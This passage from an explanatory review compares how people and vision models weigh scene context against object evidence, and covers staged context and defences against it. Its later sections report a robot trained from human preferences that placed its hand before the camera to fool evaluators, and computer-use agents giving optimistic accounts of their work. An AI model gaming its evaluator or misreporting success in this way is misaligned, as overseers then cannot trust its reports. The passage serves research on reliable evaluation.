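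A smaller drop in accuracy also doesn't mean that an observer is better at the task. CRTNet's accuracy fell more than people's did when the scene didn't fit the object, but it still named more of the objects correctly.

As in *Noise or Signal*, the fair comparison is between the two edited versions, because pasting alone lowered people's accuracy. They named 56.0% of the smallest objects in the original photographs but 18.8% after the researchers pasted them into fitting scenes. CRTNet's accuracy fell less, from 50.2% to 43.9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that unnatural edges and wrong relative sizes may have reduced the benefit of a fitting scene.

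Zhang and colleagues placed objects on textures that imitated the original scene's colours and patterns but showed nothing recognisable. People were slightly less accurate with these images than with the object alone. A background photograph that doesn't fit the object therefore lowers accuracy partly because it adds clutter and partly because of what it shows.

### Giant toothbrushes

In some situations, people rely on context and networks do not. In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017) asked 60 people to search computer-generated scenes for a named object, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom. They had one second to search each scene and could move their eyes freely. Half of the scenes contained the object, and in a third of those it was in a likely place but three to four times its normal size.

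People missed the giant objects more often than the normal-sized ones. Among the 30 objects that most people could easily name in isolation, the miss rate was 29% for giant objects and 16% for normal-sized ones. The researchers also enlarged some whole scenes, so that the object was just as big on the screen but in proportion to everything else. People found nearly all of these objects, so large size alone did not explain the misses.

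People missed 24% of the giant objects and 12% of the normal-sized ones even when their eyes landed on or very near them, so the misses weren't only due to looking in the wrong place. This is stronger evidence of an override than the glimpses in the other experiments provide, because the object was large, easy to recognise and often directly in view. But a one-second search allows only a few quick looks, and the effect shrank towards the end of the experiment, when people had seen several giant objects.

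Eckstein and colleagues also report that d′ fell from 2.09 for normal objects to 1.68 for giant ones. But both figures use the same false-alarm rate, which is much the same problem as in Biederman's analysis. People may therefore have seen the giant toothbrush and been unwilling to call it one, rather than missed it. Separating these two explanations would require pictures with giant objects that merely resemble toothbrushes.

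Three object detectors, including Faster R-CNN and a version of YOLO, gave giant and normal-sized objects similar probabilities. However, they had learned only three of the 14 kinds of object that people searched for, so the researchers tested them on 12 of the 42 scenes that people saw, plus 31 others. The detectors also had an easier task. People had to find the object and decide whether it was there, whereas the researchers scored each detector by the highest probability it assigned to the correct label in any box overlapping the object.

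Ignoring relative size has a cost. In one photograph, Faster R-CNN gave a 50% probability that a computer keyboard near someone's hand was a mobile phone, although the keyboard was about five times the size of the hand. Eckstein and colleagues point out that one expects to find a phone near a hand. If the hand raised the probability, this is an error caused by action context, but nobody tested the photograph with the hand removed. When 60 other people saw this and similar photographs for a second, with a box around the object, they rarely made the same mistakes. (The researchers had picked some of these photographs because the detector got them wrong, so they don't show how common such errors are.)

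Eckstein and colleagues argue that people miss giant objects because the brain has a useful strategy of quickly dismissing things of the wrong size. In an ordinary bathroom, something shaped like a toothbrush but as long as the sink is almost never a toothbrush.

### Better answers from smaller crops

*Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues, 2026) compared people with a more recent model, Side4Video, on first-person footage of cooking and other kitchen tasks. The researchers took 36 clips of about two seconds each and made four smaller crops of each, one from each corner. They then cropped the ones in which people could still recognise the action, and repeated this up to seven times. More than 4,000 people typed short descriptions of the action, while the model chose among verbs such as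 "put", "open" and "wash".

Here the hand and the object it is handling are direct evidence of the action, and the other objects in the kitchen are context.

Cropping turned 866 of the model's right answers wrong and 257 of its wrong answers right. The crops that led to corrections kept more of the surroundings, on average, than those that led to errors, which would be surprising if the corrections came from removing misleading surroundings. Both kinds of crop removed similar amounts of the object in the person's hand.

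| Change in the model's answer | Average loss of the handled object | Average loss of other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 14.4 points | 9.7 points |
| Wrong to right | 13.2 points | 5.9 points |

(The losses are percentage points of the area visible in the full clip.)

In one clip of somebody putting something down, the model correctly answered "put" from a crop that kept 79% of the other objects but only 3% of the handled object and almost none of the hand. It wrongly answered "close" from a crop that kept most of the hand and the handled object but almost none of the surroundings. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues conclude that the model relies heavily on the environment. The average differences in the table are small, but the example shows how a model can get the right answer from the surroundings instead of the action. "Put" is presumably one of the most common verbs in kitchen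 footage, so a model that defaults to it when a worktop is visible will often be right.

Crops that turned people's answers from right to wrong removed an average of 24 points of the handled object, which suggests that people depended on the object more than the model did. The 257 improvements have no human equivalent because the researchers stopped cropping once fewer than half of the viewers recognised the action. They chose this rule partly because people in a pilot had rarely recovered from a failure.

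Another of the study's comparisons is less fair than it looks. At the crop where people failed to recognise the action, their accuracy fell by between 31 and 43 points, depending on the action, while the model's confidence changed much less and sometimes rose. But the researchers chose these crops because people failed there. If they had chosen the crops where the model failed, its decline would probably have looked steep and people's more gradual. The two scores also measure different things, since one is the share of people who were right and the other is a single model's confidence.

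### What a fair comparison would hold equal

Viewing time matters most for interpreting the two studies with pasted and rendered objects. Karev expects that people with unlimited time would have named nearly everything in the virtual rooms. Zhang and colleagues found little difference between exposures of 50 and 200 milliseconds, but even 200 milliseconds leaves hardly any time to look around. The background barely affected the people who watched whole mimes. A fair test would therefore include both brief and unlimited viewing, and would give people the same enlarged crop of the object that some networks receive.

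The form of the answer also affects the comparison. People in these two studies could type any name, while the networks in the pasting experiment chose from 55 categories. A network that detects only something small and metallic can choose the most likely of the 55, but a person has to come up with the name. But the networks got no credit for a vague but acceptable answer such as "container". A yes-or-no question, as in ORIC, tells the viewer what to look for.

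Some recent studies match these conditions more closely. In *LAION-C* (2025), 19 people saw distorted pictures for 2.5 seconds each and chose among 16 categories, much as a classifier would. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested 50 people on objects broken into fragments. The participants chose from 12 categories, and the researchers converted the models' answers to the same 12.

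*GestaltBench* (2026) used the same questions and scoring for people and three vision-language models. Its 60 items require combining local details into a larger figure. The two people who took this version averaged 66.7%, while Qwen3.7-Plus scored 30.0%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28.3% and GPT-5.5 18.3%. Two people are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is large, and question format cannot explain it. None of these three studies tests objects in unlikely scenes, so they are more useful as examples of method than as evidence about context.

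Even if people and models were equally accurate, they might make mistakes for different reasons. Researchers often compare how accuracy rises and falls across conditions. In the virtual rooms, the correlation between human and model accuracy was 0.89 for CRTNet and 0.66 for DenseNet. But a correlation can be high just because small objects are hard for both people and models. For the pasted objects, Karev's published figures give a correlation of 0.82 between people and DenseNet, although DenseNet received almost no context.

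Comparing answers to individual pictures, and checking how well people agree with one another, is more informative. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025) made a similar comparison using a game in which players identify pictures from other people's descriptions. Where the researchers could make the comparison, the models' pattern of success matched people's less closely than different groups of people matched each other. For out-of-context pictures, the wrong answers would be especially useful, because a mistake that suits the scene points to the influence of context, while a mistake that resembles the object points to poor vision.

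A fair test should also match the strength of the object evidence. The table does this roughly, using Karev's figures to compare people and three networks at object sizes where they did about equally well with the object alone.

| | Object alone | Pasted, fitting | Pasted, unfitting | Difference between scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, objects about 8 degrees across | 77.4% | 70.7% | 59.0% | 11.7 points |
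| CRTNet, about 4 degrees | 76.6% | 87.3% | 51.1% | 36.2 points |
| CATNet, about 8 degrees | 74.8% | 78.9% | 47.6% | 31.3 points |
| DenseNet, about 8 degrees | 74.9% | 67.2% | 63.5% | 3.7 points |

In this comparison, the scene affected CRTNet and CATNet about three times as much as it affected people. The match is imperfect because object sizes and answer formats differ, and people saw the images only briefly. But the result suggests that these two networks relied more on the scene than people did when the object evidence was about equally good.

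The same approach would work for action context. Researchers could hide everything except the object and the fingers around it, find photographs in which people and a model name the object equally well, and then reveal the rest of the person. If revealing a hand at the ear made the model mistake more bananas for phones but left people's answers unchanged, better recognition of the object itself could not explain the difference.

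## What changes when someone can stage the context?

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose or edited the surroundings, and the people in the pictures had nothing to gain from a model's answer. Drivers and website owners often have something to gain, and training can push an AI agent towards whatever earns it a good score. *Staged context* is surroundings or behaviour that someone arranges to affect a model's judgment. It can mislead even a model that learned the correct weight for every cue, because those weights reflect how people behaved in the training pictures.

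### A hand at the ear on purpose

In the original example, 40% of people holding phones and 1% of people holding bananas had a hand at the ear, so the pose favoured "phone" by 40 to 1. Suppose another 3% of banana holders now strike the pose on purpose. Then 4% of banana holders have a hand at the ear, and the likelihood ratio falls to 0.4 / 0.04, or 10 to 1.

The blurred object favoured a banana by 5 to 1, so the odds of a phone are now 1/5 × 10 = 2, a probability of 67%. A model trained on the older pictures still multiplies by 40 and gives 89%. That estimate implies about 11 bananas in 100 such pictures, but there are about 33.

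| Banana holders who strike the pose on purpose | Likelihood ratio of the pose | Probability that the blurred object is a phone | Answer of the older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 89% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 36 | 88% | 89% |
| 3% | 10 | 67% | 89% |
| 7% | 5 | 50% | 89% |
| 39% | 1 | 17% | 89% |

Staging the context does little harm when the object is clear. When the evidence from the object itself favours a banana over a phone by 1,000 to 1, the older model gives a 4% probability of a phone instead of the correct 1%, and it still answers "banana".

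People can also avoid a pose. In the original figures, 60% of phone holders and 99% of banana holders did not have a hand at the ear, so the absence of that pose favoured a banana over a phone by 1.65 to 1. If phone users learn to avoid the pose until only 1% of them show it, its absence is equally common in both groups and is no longer evidence about the object. The older model still treats it as evidence against a phone. That error is small here, but it grows with the reliability of the cue in training. If 95% of phone users in the training pictures had a hand at the ear, its absence would count against a phone by about 20 to 1, and anyone trying to hide a phone would benefit from lowering it.

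These calculations assume that a staged pose looks the same as an ordinary one and does not change how the object looks. They also average over the whole population. If one banana holder in 1,000 stages the pose, the average likelihood ratio hardly changes, but if those people all stand in front of the same camera, the ratio for that camera could be close to 1.

### Evidence that people can buy

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats this problem as a game between a "Jury" that makes decisions and a "Contestant" who wants a favourable one. It starts from the finding that children do better at school if their parents own many books. A school could use the number of books to choose its pupils, but parents who knew this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

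The Jury first publishes its rule, and the Contestant then decides whether to change their own features. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected gains 2 by being accepted, and makes the change only if it costs less than 2. The Jury's score depends on whether its decision was right for the Contestant's *original* features.

Suppose the school wants families who own more than 50 books, and an extra book costs 0.02. If it accepts anyone with at least 51 books, a family with none can buy 51 for 1.02, so everyone qualifies. If it requires 150, a family with 51 books will buy 99 more for 1.98, while a family with 50 would have to pay 2 and gives up. The school again admits exactly the families it wanted, but those with 51 to 149 books have to buy more to get in, even though they already owned more than 50.

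This solution works because the school knows the price and every family pays the same one. Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal rule for a broad class of costs. For costs in general, even getting close to the optimum is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. They also tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was only roughly right, though they modelled the spammers' responses instead of observing them.

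Putting a hand to the ear takes much less effort than producing 99 books. The pose is also either present or absent, so the Jury cannot require more of it. For anyone with a reason to stage it, the gain almost always outweighs the effort. Making a banana look like a phone in a sharp close-up is harder, which is a reason to expect object evidence to survive staging better than action context.

Hardt and colleagues say that keeping the rule secret is a weak defence, because information leaks and outsiders can learn about a rule from its decisions. Drivers who read in the news that someone was fined for scratching an ear learn which cue the cameras respond to.

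### Why the best fit can still be too trusting

The obvious remedy is to collect new pictures and retrain the model, which would lower the weight of the pose from 40 to 10. In Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, this remedy turns out to leave too much weight on the data. Their judge estimates a person's true quality from a score that the person can inflate, and people inflate it more when the judge relies on it more. If *w* is the weight that the judge gives the score, a simple version of the model is

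score = true quality + *w* × gaming ability

estimate = *w* × score + a constant

Suppose that quality and gaming ability vary equally and independently. With the best constant, the average squared error is then

(1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴

The first term is the error from underweighting real differences between people. The second is the error from gaming, which rises steeply with the weight because a heavier weight both encourages gaming and lets more of it affect the estimate.

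A naive judge studies scores from before anyone had a reason to inflate them, finds that they match true quality exactly, and sets *w*, the weight it gives them, to 1. People then start gaming the scores. If the judge refits the weight to the new scores, it gets 1 / (1 + *w*²) = 0.5, where *w* is the previous weight. People game less under this lighter weight, so the next fit gives 0.8 and the one after that 0.61. The weight eventually settles at about 0.68, where it is the best fit to the scores people produce in response to it.

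| How the judge chooses the weight | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fits it before anyone games | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refits until it settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Chooses the optimum and keeps to it | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The naive judge does no better than one who ignores the score. The optimal weight of 0.59 is below the best fit because, near the best fit, lowering the weight slightly makes the estimates hardly any worse for a given set of scores but makes everyone game less. Scores produced under a weight of 0.59 have a best fit of 0.74, so the judge has to keep using a lower weight than the data suggest and always seems to be wasting information. In this example, refitting achieves most of the improvement, and lowering the weight further from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces the remaining error by only about 9%.

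Frankel and Kartik's result assumes linear rules and a judge who can commit to a weight. A bank with many competitors may be unable to commit, because it would lose business to them if it underused credit data. People must also differ in how much they game, because a judge could subtract an exaggeration that was the same for everyone. When there is little scope for manipulation, the optimal weight returns to the naive one. If the people of lowest quality game the most, their scores move closer to everyone else's, and the optimal weight can exceed the naive one, though it stays below the best-fit weight.

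An object detector also differs from this judge because it chooses between labels and its cues are not a single number. The general argument still applies, but only if people respond to the detector. Suppose the 3% who hold a banana to the ear do it to amuse their friends. They will do so however much weight a model gives the pose, so 10 is the right likelihood ratio and a lower one would discard information. If they do it to trigger the detector, a lower ratio may be justified. Frankel and Kartik also suggest reducing the weight most for the features that are easiest to manipulate, which here would mean relying less on the pose and relatively more on the object.

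### A person in front of the camera

Someone on camera could cause a false alarm by adopting a suspicious pose without the object the system is meant to detect, or a miss by carrying the object while behaving normally. The school alerts over a clarinet and a crisp packet suggest that harmless behaviour can set off a response, but neither student staged anything. The effect of deliberate staging on such systems is therefore an inference from the theory.

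The two kinds of staging probably attract different people. Causing a false alarm takes only a gesture, but it draws attention and can bring a fine or armed police, which should deter most people. Someone who has the forbidden object gains much more from looking ordinary. Misses should therefore rise most among the people the system is supposed to find.

An ordinary test would not reveal this. Suppose a traffic camera system catches 90% of drivers who hold a phone to the ear and 20% of those who hold it elsewhere. If 40% of phone users hold it to the ear, the system catches 48% of them overall. If they all start holding it elsewhere, the system will catch 20% of them but still score 48% on its old test pictures.

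Hoaxes would also add to alarm fatigue, and staff who responded by demanding stronger evidence would miss more real weapons.

Innocent people may change their behaviour too, like the families who have to buy books they don't need. Drivers who know that scratching an ear can lead to a fine may stop doing it in front of a camera, which makes the pose stronger evidence of phone use. If the share of people without phones who have a hand at the ear fell from 1% to 0.5%, and phone users carried on as before, the likelihood ratio of the pose would rise from 40 to 80. The effect of publishing a rule therefore depends on which group changes its behaviour more.

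### A user who describes the picture

A user of a vision-language model can write that a picture shows a phone, which takes even less effort than raising a hand. This text can override the object evidence in the same way as scene context or action context, although it is neither, since it is not in the image.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested ten models on questions about images, adding a text that was true, false or irrelevant. GPT-4o wrote the true and false descriptions, and each text followed a warning that it might contain errors. The table shows how often some of the models answered correctly with the image alone and with a false description added.

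| Model | Everyday photographs, image alone | Everyday photographs, false text | Documents, image alone | Documents, false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 67% | 68% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 71% | 85% | 74% |
| Claude Haiku | 50% | 26% | 69% | 40% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86% | 51% | 91% | 58% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83% | 43% | 64% | 15% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79% | 29% | 54% | 10% |

This comes close to the fixed-object test, because only the text changes. LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered 79% of the questions about photographs correctly from the image alone, so it had enough visual evidence for most of them. The false text must have reversed at least 64% of those correct answers. That is much stronger evidence of an override than most results for unusual scenes, where the object may have been hard to see.

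Relying on the text makes sense as long as users are honest. GPT-4o answered 90% of the questions about photographs correctly with only a true description, and 78% with only the image, so favouring text would make sense for a model trained on honest captions. But a false description written in the same style gives no sign that it is unreliable.

Instructions made little difference. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text in 16.8% of conflicts when told to focus on the text and in 14.2% when told to focus on the image. Models relied more on the text when it came before the image.

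In one task, the models had to identify a website's brand from a screenshot and the page's code. In some cases the code named a false brand, as it might on a phishing site, whose makers have an obvious motive to deceive. Molmo-7B-D's accuracy fell from 87% to 41%, while that of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet stayed about the same. Qwen2-VL-7B fell only from 90% to 86%, although it had done badly with false descriptions of photographs, so resistance to false text depends on the task as well as the model.

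### Strong evidence or too much weight?

A model may follow the text because it gives text too much weight, or because the text is stronger evidence than the image. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) separated these explanations in four open models. They used 2,765 questions about documents, photographs and real-world scenes, each with a text and an image that supported different answers. They weakened the text by replacing some of its words at random, and the image by blurring it.

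They first measured how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other with neither source, with the text alone and with the image alone. From these measurements they predicted its answer when it had both:

log-odds = prior log-odds + *a* × text evidence + *b* × image evidence

If *a* and *b* are both 1, this is the rule for combining cues in logarithms. Barua and colleagues chose the two weights using only cases where at most one source was degraded, then used them to predict the models' preferences in new cases where both were. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models' preferences and 69% in the fourth, Gemma 3. The assumption that a model follows whichever source it finds more convincing explained only 45% to 61%. The same weights also gave accurate predictions when the researchers weakened the evidence in other ways, by blacking out parts of the image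 and making the text less relevant.

Vankadaru and DuTell used a similar sum, but it explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in their models' choices. Barua and colleagues measured the evidence separately for every question and varied its strength over a much wider range, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

With a clean image and text, the average text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence on a logarithmic scale, depending on the model and the task. For example, if the image favours one answer by 100 to 1, text that is twice as strong favours the other by 10,000 to 1. But two of the models, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V, gave the image more weight than the text. On everyday photographs, Qwen3.5's weight for text was 0.56 times its weight for images. If the image has full weight, the text in this example counts as 10,000 to the power of 0.56, or about 174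 to 1, which is still slightly stronger than the image's 100 to 1.

A model that leans towards the picture can still appear to trust text blindly, because the text states the answer outright while the model has to work it out from the image. Giving text less weight would help against false statements but would also make the model rely less on true ones. The right weight depends on how often users lie, which the model cannot tell from a fluent sentence.

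The four models are small. Barua and colleagues also did not treat either answer as correct, so their results describe how models resolve a conflict, not how often they are wrong. Deng and colleagues tested older models, but even among these, Claude Sonnet resisted most false descriptions.

### A robot hand in front of an object

An AI agent's actions can change its surroundings, including what an evaluator sees of its work. The best-known example comes from a training method that OpenAI and DeepMind developed together and introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A person watches two short clips of an agent and chooses the one that comes closer to the goal. A second model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions become the reward that trains the agent. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way from about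 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Instead of picking anything up, it learned to put its hand in the camera's line of sight, which looked like a grasp to the people watching.

The hand at the ear shows how this can happen. Suppose 80% of successful grasps and 2% of failed attempts look like a grasp from the camera's position. The likelihood ratio is then 40 in favour of success, and an evaluator is right to trust the appearance of a grasp. But a failure that looks like a grasp earns the same reward as a real one, and hovering in front of an object is presumably easier to learn than picking it up. If training continues until 80% of failures also look like grasps, the likelihood ratio falls to 1, and the appearance is no longer evidence of success.

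DeepMind (2020) wrote that the agent had "learned to fool the human evaluator". The agent could do this without any idea of the evaluator, since training reinforces whatever behaviour earns approval. This kind of staging differs from a driver hiding a phone because nobody has to plan it. It becomes more common because the evaluator relies on the cue.

The single camera angle gave the evaluators little evidence of whether the hand was touching the object, so their mistake was not clearly a case of context overriding direct evidence. OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. With better evidence of contact, the evaluators did not have to become more suspicious of everything that looked like a grasp.

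### Models that score robots

Vision-language models now often serve as evaluators. Their verdicts can be used as rewards in training, determine which recordings go into a dataset, or trigger another attempt by a robot. *FailBench* tested 13 of these models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources and reported that they tend to judge attempts successful when the evidence is ambiguous.

The main score was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a model labels correctly. A model that always answers "success" scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. *FailBench* found that models did well when they could judge the outcome by seeing which object had moved, and badly when the outcome depended on whether two things were touching. On assembly tasks that required precise contact, no model scored above 0.60.

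One recording accidentally reproduces the illusion from 2017. A gripper never closed, but from one camera some grapes seemed to be between its jaws. Two other cameras showed the grapes still on the table. Gemma 4 received all three views and answered that the robot had succeeded. Because the model had the contrary evidence, this is closer to an override than the original case. In another recording, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the same model wrote in its reasoning that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. Video models similarly assumed that a diver had entered the water.

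The evidence that models are generally biased towards judging attempts successful is weaker than these examples suggest, and comes mainly from an informal reading of one model's reasoning. In a set of 30 scripted failures, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 18 as successes in one run and 13 in another. But RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect failures, had the opposite bias. On another set, it labelled all 30 failures as failures, along with 28 of the 30 successes. It had previously been about 81% accurate on a test where 80% of the attempts were failures, which is little better than always answering "failure".

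*RoboReward* (2026) also shows errors in both directions. On a drawer-opening task, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave five out of five to a robot that had left the drawer closed and two out of five to a robot that had opened it.

Some false successes occur because a model's threshold for calling an attempt successful is too low. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a scoring model judged too many attempts successful when it answered "yes" or "no" directly. Counting an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 80% substantially reduced false successes. This changes only response bias, so it also risks rejecting more real successes.

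The probabilities can still be informative. In *TOPReward* (2026), a score based on Qwen3-VL-32B's probabilities ranked a successful attempt above a failed one in 96.5% of pairs, without any special training. But the test used 279 attempts from a single collection, and a judge's accuracy can vary widely between collections. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 across the real-world sources in FailBench.

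Most of the failures in these tests were not staged, and nobody had trained the robots to get favourable verdicts from the models that judged them. The results therefore show how often a judge accepts an unstaged failure. A robot trained on that judge's verdicts would tend to produce more of the failures the judge accepts.

### Agents that use a computer

The same problem arises with agents that book tables, shop or edit files on a computer. A judge usually receives one or more of the following: screenshots of the run, a list of the agent's actions, and the agent's final answer. The agent produces the list and the answer, and its actions determine what appears on the screen.

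In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared three automatic judges with human verdicts on 140 runs labelled by their own team and 106 labelled by outside annotators. The table gives the results for the two sets in that order.

| Judge and the model it uses | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
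| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

Unlike WebJudge, the WebVoyager judge reads the agent's final answer. When both used the same model, they accepted almost the same share of failures, so trust in the final answer cannot be the only cause of these errors. Replacing the older models with GPT-5.2 made both judges accept fewer failures but reject more successes, which looks partly like a change in response bias.

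Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier first lists the requirements from the task alone. It then looks for the most relevant screenshots for each requirement and gives them precedence over the agent's claims. The researchers developed it using the first set of runs, so 8% is a better estimate of its false success rate than 1%. It still rejects about three in ten real successes.

False successes matter most when developers train on the accepted runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its runs. At the rates for the second set, the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o would accept 26 successes and 42 failures out of every 100 runs, so most accepted runs would be failures. The Universal Verifier would accept about 21 successes and 6 failures.

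Such judges can also inflate published results. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the usual judge marked 90.6% of a GPT-5-based agent's tasks as successful, while the Universal Verifier marked 71.0%. The true success rate is probably between the two, because the usual judge accepts too many failures and the Universal Verifier rejects too many successes.

People miss failures as well. After the outside annotators saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether a task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute the changes to failures the annotators had overlooked, though some annotators may have deferred to the verifier.

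An agent's own account of its actions is weak evidence even when the agent hasn't been trained to mislead. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) notes that such accounts are often optimistic. An agent may report that it clicked a button when the screenshot shows it missed. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that confident wording in an agent's stated reasoning could raise its judged success rate about 20 percentage points above the true rate.

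Screenshots are better evidence, but they can leave out the fact that determines whether a task succeeded. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* gives the example of an agent that types the right formula into a spreadsheet but closes the window before the program has saved the file. Every screenshot looks correct even though the task failed, so the paper's judge can read files and query databases as well as look at the screen. *VeriCUA* (2026) likewise separates what an agent attempted from what it changed, and treats a report of completion as a claim to check. Its verifier reached more decisions, without accepting more failed runs, when it could read the computer's state directly.

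## Can a model be made to weigh the object more and the context less?

A program that judges a computer-using agent can sometimes open the file to check what the agent saved. A model that judges a driver from a traffic camera has only the picture, so its developers must either improve how well it recognizes the object or change how much weight it gives the surroundings.

The most direct way to reduce the weight of context is to make pictures that conflict with it count more in training. In the phone and banana example, a hand at the ear favoured a phone by 40 to 1. If each picture of a banana at the ear counts ten times in training, a model learns a ratio of about 4 to 1 instead.

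That ratio no longer matches ordinary pictures. The blurred object whose appearance favoured a banana by 5 to 1 now has odds of 4 to 5 of being a phone, so the model answers "banana", though eight in nine such objects are phones. The change barely helps with the clear banana, because a model with the correct ratio already recognised it. Extra weight on rare pictures therefore helps a model that had overrated the pose, for example by counting it twice. If the model already had the correct ratio, the extra weight prevents some errors on unusual pictures but causes more on ordinary ones.

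### Separating an object from its companion

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid this trade-off in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*. To find the objects in COCO-Stuff most affected by context, they divided a model's average probability for an object when a frequent companion was present by its average when the companion was absent. They kept the 20 pairs with the highest ratios, such as skis and people, and tested two ways of making the model rely less on the companion.

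One method is an overlap penalty. For each label, a map shows which regions of the picture raise the network's score for that label. The penalty multiplies the skateboard map by the person map at every position and adds the sum of these products to the loss, which pushes the network to base "skateboard" on the board and "person" on the person. Training could also lower this sum by moving both maps to irrelevant parts of the picture, so a second penalty keeps each map close to the original network's.

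The other method splits the 2,048 numbers that the network uses to summarise each picture into two halves. When skis appear without a person, training replaces one half with its recent average, so the network has to recognise the skis from the other half alone. Pictures of skis with a skier train both halves, and the finished network uses both for every picture. The training set shows skis with a person 2,180 times and without one only 29 times, so training gives each picture of skis alone √(2,180/29), or about 8.7, times as much weight.

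In *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the methods from scratch. The table gives the average precision for the 20 objects, with the original result first and the replication second.

| Training method | Companion absent | Companion present |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.5, 23.9 | 66.2, 65.0 |
| Overlap penalty | 26.4, 26.9 | 64.9, 64.2 |
| Feature split | 28.8, 28.1 | 66.0, 64.8 |
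| Tenfold weight on pictures without the companion | 30.4, 28.5 | 60.8, 60.0 |
| Deleting pictures that show both | 28.4, 29.0 | 28.7, 59.6 |

The replication confirms the main result. The feature split improved recognition without the companion by about four points and lowered recognition with the companion by only 0.2 points, whereas tenfold weighting lowered the latter by at least five. The two studies' results differ sharply only in how much deleting pictures reduced recognition.

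The difference between the two columns exaggerates how much the models rely on companions. According to Kim and colleagues, the test for skis without a person has nine pictures of skis among 39,520, while the test with a person has 984 among 40,495. Suppose a model finds two thirds of the skis in both tests and gives 40 false alarms in each. Its precision is 13% in the first and 94% in the second, although it detects skis equally well in both. Comparing methods within a column avoids this problem. But with only nine pictures of skis, the 24-point gain that Singh and colleagues report could depend on a few of them.

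The feature split was also sensitive to how it was set up. Kim and colleagues found that, without the extra weight on rare pictures, it scored 23.6 when the companion was absent, slightly below standard training. The extra weight alone scored 24.0. Giving the object 1,280 of the 2,048 numbers instead of 1,024 reduced the score from 28.1 to 24.8. The overlap penalty needed a stronger safeguard than the original paper specified, because the maps otherwise drifted away from the objects. In the replication, the split brought no benefit on a collection of animals labelled with attributes such as "spots".

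Neither method directly addresses action context. The companion is often a person, but the training labels record only that somebody is present, not what they are doing. Singh and colleagues also warn that the overlap penalty may fail for pairs that cover each other, such as a person and a shirt. A phone in somebody's hand is a similar case.

### Making the missing pictures

Counting the same 29 photographs of skis several times adds no new views. In *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026) generated new pictures instead. Erasing a skier with ordinary inpainting tends to leave the skis floating, so they adapted an image generator to each photograph by teaching it a new word for the background. They could then ask for skis against that background without a person. A separate program checked the results and kept about 96,000 pictures that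 showed the object without what usually appears with it.

A network trained with these pictures scored 29.5 on Singh and colleagues' test when the companion was absent, about five points more than with standard training. When the companion was present, it scored 66.4, compared with 64.8 for standard training, so it did no worse on ordinary photographs.

Adding pictures to the training data helps only if they are the right kind. Liang and colleagues used NICO, a collection of 60 kinds of object in six kinds of setting, and measured accuracy on the worst combination of object and setting. Accuracy was 35.0% with standard training and 33.5% after adding 229,000 pictures generated from simple captions. Their own pictures raised it to 49.2% and slightly raised overall accuracy, to 85.8%. An earlier method that selected pictures that were difficult for the classifier also reached 49.2%, so the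 benefit does not require learning each photograph's background.

Pasting objects into training pictures takes fewer resources than generating whole scenes. Developers already do this, but they usually choose the objects without considering what the picture contains. Gairola and colleagues identify the largest object in each picture and favour pasting objects that rarely appear with it. This narrowed the gap between typical and unusual pairings by up to 1.6 percentage points on real photographs and 23.0 on their artificial scenes, without lowering overall performance.

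The result for photographs is the better guide to practical use, and 1.6 points is a small part of the measured gaps of 5 to 11 points. The artificial scenes also favour this training, because the researchers used the same co-occurrence figures to choose which objects to paste in and which combinations to test.

### Letting confidence decide

A fixed weight for context is bound to be wrong for some pictures, since a blurred object needs more help than a clear one. *When Pigs Fly* describes how CRTNet, the network that combines a close-up of the object with the whole photograph, adjusts the weight for each picture:

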